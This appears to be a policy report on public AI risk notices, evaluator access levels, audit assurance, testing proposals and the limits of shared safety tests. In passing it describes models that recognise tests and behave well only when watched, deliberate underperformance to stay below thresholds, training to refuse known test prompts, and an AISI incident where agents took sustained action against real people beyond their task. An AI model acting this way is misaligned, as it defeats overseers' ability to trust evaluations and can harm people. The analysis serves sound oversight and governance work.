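Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI models. Cai and Guan recommend contracts that require suppliers to hand over model documentation and let the host country's regulators audit the terms on which the country uses the model. A government worried about safety could also require the supplier to name the exact version, share the test results behind any safety claim, and give notice before changing the model. It could then tell the public what the supplier has promised and what happens if the promise is false.

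A supplier may prefer to lose a small country's business than accept its terms. Buying jointly with neighbours would help, but Cai and Guan acknowledge that cooperation between developing countries has not yet produced joint procurement.

The closest working example is a 2025 pilot in Singapore, though it wasn't a procurement scheme. It paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested whole applications instead of the bare models, and found that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on the use. Far fewer mistakes are tolerable in a clinic than in a customer service chatbot. In June, *Singapore taking first steps on ‘nutrition label’ for AI apps* (Goh, 2026) reported that the country had since taken first steps towards a voluntary label. Both schemes cover products that people choose to use.

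Singapore is also working directly with a supplier, Microsoft. On 12 June, they signed an agreement to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). A small state can learn a lot this way, but Microsoft sells AI, so any public statement that draws on its help should mention the company.

Evidence from suppliers covers only the systems that the government buys. Criminals don't sign procurement contracts.

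### Advice that needs no threshold

Bloomberg describes Britain's government AI body as the best-funded in the world, but Britain's AI minister argued in September that testing isn't enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Any government can act on that without access to a model. AISI's advice after its Mythos tests, such as installing updates and keeping logs, didn't depend on the test results.

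This kind of advice is honest because it makes no claim about the model. But it's the same every month, so people may stop reading it, and it gives a hospital director no reason to spend money this week instead of next year. A test result from elsewhere can give the director that reason.

Precautions also suit cyber risks better than biological ones. A business can install an update, but a household can do very little about a new pathogen. The government itself has to take most of the useful precautions against biological risks, such as disease surveillance.

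### Whom would people believe?

Surveys give governments little help in deciding whose name to put on a safety notice. Dias cites surveys that found high trust in AI in Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Morocco, Paraguay and Indonesia, and scepticism or lack of interest in some other countries. These surveys measured trust in the technology, and someone who likes using a chatbot may still not believe a ministry, a foreign institute or the developer when they call it safe.

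The 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues is more relevant, since most respondents wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds. But all 166 were experts, and farmers in Paraguay may see things differently.

Where people already trust AI a great deal, they may take "we have no findings" to mean "it's safe". A government can check for this misreading by showing a draft of its guidance to a few dozen people and asking whether the government has tested the model. If many say yes, the draft needs rewriting.

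### A notice about an untested model

Suppose a company called Northgate releases Heron 2, a model that is very good at hacking. The British institute has published a test of it. A country with no testing body wants to tell its public something useful the next day. The first column of the table below is the full notice, and the other two show where each statement comes from.

| Text of the notice | Status | Basis |
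|---|---|---|
| Northgate released the AI model Heron 2 on 10 May. Anyone with an account can use it. | Supported | Anyone can check this |
| We have not tested it. | Supported | The government knows what it has done |
| Britain's AI Security Institute reports that Heron 2 took over a small simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. | Borrowed | A published test by an independent body |
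| Northgate says the public version refuses most requests to attack computers. | Borrowed | A claim by a company with a stake in the answer |
| We do not know how well it refuses requests in our national language. | Unknown | A local test could settle this within weeks |
| We do not know whether it can break into well-defended systems. | Unknown | Only a tester with fuller access could find out |
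| Install security updates today, turn on two-step login, and keep a backup that is not connected to your network. | Supported | Good advice whatever the model can do |
| If you run a hospital, power or water service, call the national cyber team this week. | Supported | A precaution based on the harm an attack would do |
| We will update this notice by 10 June, or sooner if Northgate changes the model. | Supported | A promise that the public can check |

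The notice gives the British result as "4 of 10 attempts" rather than 40%, because that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It also keeps the test conditions, because without them people could easily repeat the result as "experts have confirmed that Heron 2 can hack our power grid", which nobody has shown.

The opposite mistake, false reassurance, is harder to spot. "We have no evidence that Heron 2 threatens this country" would be true, but it would be just as true of any model the government had never looked at. Putting "We have not tested it" near the top prevents readers from taking the statement as evidence that the model is safe.

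The notice does not mention a threshold. If Northgate had announced that Heron 2 had crossed the company's own threshold, the government could add this, but it would have to attribute the claim and explain what the company means by it. Most readers would learn more from the line about the simulated network.

Suppose Northgate then replaces Heron 2 with Heron 2.1 on 20 May. The British result is still true of the old version, so the government should keep it in the notice, with the version number and test date, and add that nobody has published a test of the new version. If a second institute later tests Heron 2.1 and sees no successes in ten attempts, the notice should report both results. The safeguards or the setup may have differed, and the new version might still succeed in up to 31% of attempts, so the advice about updates and backups should stay the same.

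## What would shared testing need, and what would it leave unsettled?

If two institutes disagree about Heron 2.1, a common test would help them find out why. To run one, both need Northgate to give them adequate access to the model. They must also be free to publish results that Northgate dislikes, and someone needs the power to act on those results. Common tasks provide none of these conditions. Several proposals from 2026 would provide some of them, and they differ most over whether developers' participation should be voluntary.

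### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill this gap. They look separately at what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then propose three access levels:

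| Level | What evaluators get | What they can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (they send prompts and read the answers) and minimal information | That the model has a dangerous ability, if they manage to bring it out | Abilities their prompts didn't bring out, and hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (they can also retrain the model on their own data and see some internal values) and substantial information | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do | Behaviour that shows up only when evaluators can alter the model's internal workings |
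| AL3 | White-box access (they can inspect and change the internal workings) and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate picture of the model's abilities | How much harm people will do with the model |

Even black-box access can let evaluators see a model's reasoning and test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. With both, they can often tell whether the model failed at a task or refused to do it. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their results depend on how well they choose which ones to try.

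Grey-box access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the rate directly by multiplying those probabilities. This works for a short, specific answer, but not for a long cyberattack that could succeed in countless ways.

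Retraining is a separate check of whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. If a small amount of extra training raises a model's score from 10% to 70%, the model probably had most of the ability already. Criminals could do the same retraining if they could download the model's weights, so this check matters most for models whose weights developers plan to release.

Time is often as scarce as access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues point out that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own tools or rerun failed tests. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the evaluators examined.

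Developers worry mainly about security. Someone who sees enough of a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and white-box access reveals much more. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. They also discuss tools that let evaluators run checks without seeing the underlying data, but these are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

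They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger ones or when the release depends on the result. But evaluators often learn the size of a jump only by testing. A developer that underestimates its model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, would offer too little access. A better rule would base the starting level on something known in advance, such as training computation or the score on a quick automated test, and let evaluators ask for more access if the early results surprise them.

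### How far to trust an audit

Access levels describe what evaluators receive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence evaluators' conclusions deserve. The scale covers the company's practices as well as its models.

AAL-1 is the highest level anyone reaches today. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their findings mainly cover one particular system. They could support the statement "this version did not complete the attack under these conditions", but not "the company would notice if an unreleased model broke out of a test". At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as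 a near-term goal for the leading ones.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. Until that level is feasible, every audit depends partly on trust that the company handed over the right model and complete records.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have learned from a perfect test of the model's hacking skills that it should be careful with the model, but only an auditor examining the company's internal practices could have found that nobody was monitoring the model.

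Assurance levels would also help the public judge a headline such as "independent auditors approve new model". A high assurance level doesn't mean that a model is safe, though readers could easily take it that way. Auditors working at AAL-2 might conclude with considerable confidence that a model is dangerous. Any public notice should therefore state the finding before the level of confidence in it.

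Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a change to the model or its surrounding software. Under that rule, findings about Heron 2 would have lapsed at the switch to Heron 2.1, without a government having to update its notice first.

### Paying the auditor and controlling the report

An auditor whose income depends on the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

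Shopping for a favourable audit would be a serious problem even if every auditor were honest. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing this. A company that hires all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one favourable report, and it could publish only that one. A public register that listed each audit before it started would show that the company had hired five auditors and published one report.

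Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that, in Britain, AISI help define the requirements for testing firms and the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them.

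Control over publication matters as much as money. On 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Some redactions may be justified, since a report on safeguards can help people get around them. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. A third party, such as a regulator, should see the full text and say publicly whether the redactions change the conclusion.

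### Somebody has to act on the result

Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee praises AISI but notes that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access a model or halt its deployment.

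The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against giving AISI those powers, because regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The argument has some merit. Developers' engineers are more likely to discuss a weakness openly with people who can't fine their employer, and an institute that had approved a model would be reluctant to publish a later test showing that it had been wrong. But this only supports giving testing and regulation to separate bodies. If no body has the power to regulate, a developer can release a model even after AISI finds that it is dangerous.

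The timing of tests also matters, especially for downloadable models. The committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. A regulator can order a company to switch off an online service, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied, so testing a downloadable model after release can only serve as a warning.

A British legal power would also have limits, because most leading developers are in the United States and China, and a ban in Britain wouldn't stop criminals elsewhere from using their models.

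### Who would test, and would developers have to agree?

Most of the current proposals date from the last four months of 2026. They differ on who would do the checking, whether developers could refuse, and what anybody else would learn:

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Compulsory? | What others would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January | Private auditors | Encouraged through government contracts and insurance | A summary or redacted report for the public, and the full one for the board and sometimes regulators |
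| AISI's plan, October | AISI and developers together | No | Technical practices that could later inform formal standards |
| Commons committee, November | Independent verifiers | Yes, backed by new legal powers | Safety evidence before release, and reports of incidents |
| American framework, November | Independent examiners inside companies | Yes | A public scale of hazard levels, with the safeguards for each |
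| Burnham's principles, November | Independent experts, possibly inside companies | Not settled | The risks developers know of, and their incidents |
| Microsoft, December | Governments, alongside companies and third parties | Yes, before release, for the most advanced models | Test evidence that other governments can reuse |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most cautious. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, partly because risks now appear during development and not only after release. AISI wants to work these out with industry and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This makes sense for a body that has no legal powers and depends on developers' goodwill, but it also means that the least careful developer can ignore the whole effort.

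The American government favours self-regulation too. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan keeps the country on a self-regulatory path. Londono (2026) argues from a libertarian position in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the plan is a positive step in many ways but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

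A signatory could give its promise of independent audits some legal force by copying the promise into the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. If it leaves the promise out, it risks only criticism.

Others in the US want compulsory checks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced models. Developers could not release a model unless they took part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill provides for classified tests, so the public might learn no more from them than from the NSA's secret benchmark.

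*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would do more for public guidance. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as existing rules sort nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each requires. Examiners inside the companies would then check those safeguards, as examiners already do at large banks. A "High" at one company may now mean something different at another, and a common scale would fix that. But nobody has yet been able to justify numbers for biological weapons, and six months is very little time to agree on them.

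Microsoft's position is more surprising, because the company sells AI. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release "at the true frontier". Microsoft also wants laws that let governments respond in steps, from asking for more information up to restricting a developer's access to computing power. It deserves some credit for asking for regulation of its own industry. But a rule that covers only the most advanced models applies to whichever companies lead at the time, so Microsoft's own burden would depend on how the law defined the frontier.

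Compulsory testing would solve the problem of access where the law applies. It wouldn't by itself help the public, because a government can force a developer to submit to a test and then keep the result secret. Such a law should require the testing body to publish at least the model version it tested, the conditions, the result and the threshold it used. Dangerous details could stay confidential.

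### Plans for an international scheme

Separate national tests would be wasteful, and a developer might have to satisfy a dozen governments. Microsoft wants governments to align their test specifications, standards of evidence and requirements for evaluators, then recognise one another's assessments where the methods are equivalent. That goes further than the common practice among medicines regulators, who rely on one another's assessments but still make their own decisions.

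OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, similarly calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. The company wants the United States to lead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Britain to shape the common standard. They want other bodies to adopt AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which several national institutes already use, including the American one. They say this would also give British firms an advantage.

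The G7 has a common reporting scheme, the Hiroshima Process framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Developers describe their practices in a standard questionnaire. The answers are easier to compare than twelve safety frameworks in different formats, but they are self-reports, and the scheme includes no tests by outsiders.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek international agreement. Burnham offered four principles to start the discussion: control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. The Commons committee is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Unlike the G7 and the international testing network, the G20 includes China. China's inclusion makes agreement harder, but a scheme without China would have no authority over the developers of many of the strongest downloadable models.

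### A repeatable test can still be wrong

If every institute in the testing network runs the same test on the same model and gets the same score, they have shown that the score is stable, but not that it is a valid measure of danger. On validity, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature.

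Testers can agree closely and still be wrong if a model recognises tests. Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see deception in about 1% of attempts (0.2 × 5%). Ten institutes could each run 10,000 attempts and agree closely on 1%, although the rate in real tasks is five times higher. Running more attempts would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

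The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that results before release did not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. In 2025, Apollo Research said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness that it was being tested. Evaluators have a better chance of noticing such awareness if they can read a model's reasoning or inspect its internal workings. In tests of ability, recognising the test matters only if the model then holds back.

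Other tests stop being informative because models become too good at them. Once two models both score 100%, the test can't show whether one is far more capable than the other. Within months, the leading models went from never beating AISI's network simulations to beating them routinely. A treaty that named a particular test would probably be out of date before most countries had ratified it. The Tony Blair Institute sensibly recommends that Britain's AI law leave thresholds, metrics and other technical details to bodies that can update them.

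A common setup can also lock in weak elicitation. If a network agrees on tools in January, those tools may not show everything a model released in June can do. A shared scheme therefore needs two results for each model, one from the fixed setup and one from the strongest setup anybody could build. ARC Prize now reports both for its puzzle games.

Realism is harder to fix because making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access to make a cyber evaluation more like a real attack. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous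 capabilities*, 2026). It could then resume most of its testing.

A sealed simulation avoids this danger but resembles a real attack less closely. Real attackers can look up information online and recruit help, so a sealed test may underestimate what they could do with a model. If nobody is defending the simulated network, as in The Last Ones, the test may instead overestimate what they could do.

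Real incidents provide a check on hazard ratings that simulations cannot. If models with a low rating are repeatedly used in serious attacks, the rating is wrong. The American framework would test its hazard levels against real incidents, and the need for that data is a good argument for mandatory incident reporting. But this check works only after attacks have happened, and waiting for attacks is unacceptable with biological weapons.

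### Would a single standard test make things worse?

The most familiar objection is that developers will train their models to do well on a known test. AISI was already keeping its detailed methods private for this reason in February 2024 (techUK, 2024). But how a developer would cheat depends on what the test measures. On a test of safeguards, a developer wants a high score and can train the model to refuse the requests that testers use. On a test of dangerous ability, a developer that wants to stay below a threshold needs a low score. Training on leaked answers would raise the score, so the developer would have to make the model fail on purpose.

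Different kinds of gaming need different defences. Evaluators can use new, private requests to catch a model that has learned to refuse a fixed list. If it refuses 98% of the public requests but only 80% of new ones of the same kind, the public score is inflated. Retraining can expose a model that underperforms on the test, which is another reason to give evaluators at least grey-box access. As with the NSA's benchmark, the tasks can stay secret even if the method is public, so the risk of gaming calls for careful test design rather than no test.

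A more serious danger is that an error in a shared tool can affect the results of every institute that uses it. In the 2024 maths exercise, Singapore's score was too low partly because of how its software extracted the answers, and the institutes noticed because their scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on a wrong score.

Using different tests would reduce the risk that every institute misses the same danger. If three institutes share a test that has a 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all three miss it is still 10%, because they share the test's blind spots. With three independent tests that each have a 10% chance of missing it, the chance falls to 0.1% (0.1³). The blind spots of real tests overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller. Using different tests would also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance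 of raising one, three independent tests have a 14% chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.95³), and a developer could reasonably ask which result counts.

A sensible compromise is for every institute to run a common core of tests and also design some of its own. The core makes results comparable, and the separate tests can reveal what it misses. Institutes could also write their own scoring software for a sample of the core tasks, which would have exposed an error like Singapore's even if everyone normally used the same tool.

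The third worry is that a standard will serve the companies that help write it. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements, but to build on practices already emerging in industry and involve industry experts from the start. Leading developers know the most about testing their models, but they can also steer a standard towards tests that their own models handle well, or procedures that only large companies can afford.

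Staff costs are a bigger barrier for small companies than the cost of running tests. A developer needs people to arrange secure access, answer evaluators' questions and prepare documents, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could strain even frontier companies. Limiting the heaviest duties to the most capable models would spare most small developers. It would also help to publish the rules, which the White House has not done for its framework. Institutes should set the tests and disclose who advised them, to keep companies from steering the standard.

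Without a common standard, each leading company judges itself against its own threshold, which already serves leading firms rather well.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose shared testing worked perfectly. Every institute had full access, the tests were valid, and all the institutes agreed there was a 5% chance that Heron 2.1 could do serious damage to power networks. Northgate could remove the danger by delaying the release for three months, which would cost it and its customers $100 million.

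Two people can accept the institutes' 5% and still disagree about delaying the model. Someone who thinks an attack wave would cost $10 billion should want the delay, because releasing the model now has an expected cost of $500 million (5% × $10 billion), while an unnecessary delay has an expected cost of $95 million (95% × $100 million). Someone who puts the damage at $1 billion would release it now, because the expected cost of doing so is only $50 million.

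Part of their disagreement is factual, and better research could narrow it. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on those facts. Losing 100 lives every year for certain has the same average toll as a one in 10,000 yearly chance of losing a million. Many people would find the second much worse, because a society may not recover from it, while others would treat the two as equal. No evaluation of a model can show which view is right.

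Averaging the harms and benefits over everyone also hides that they fall on different people. A delay would hurt Northgate and its customers, while the victims of an attack might live in a country where nobody uses Heron.

A technical standard can contain value judgements that are easy to miss. Suppose an institute calls a model "below the threshold" when it is 95% sure that the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. The institute has decided how often it is willing to be wrong and what success rate is too high. Both decisions depend on how bad a missed danger would be. Testing bodies should publish both numbers, explain why they chose them, and let someone with political authority change them.

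The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. Microsoft also accepts that some abilities may become too consequential to leave to private decisions. At present, each company sets its own limit. Government decisions would give the people exposed to the risk some say, at least if they can vote in the country that decides. British voters can't remove an American official who approves a model that criminals then use in Britain. Only an international agreement could give them influence over that decision, and the governments negotiating it would have to settle how much risk they are willing to impose on one another.
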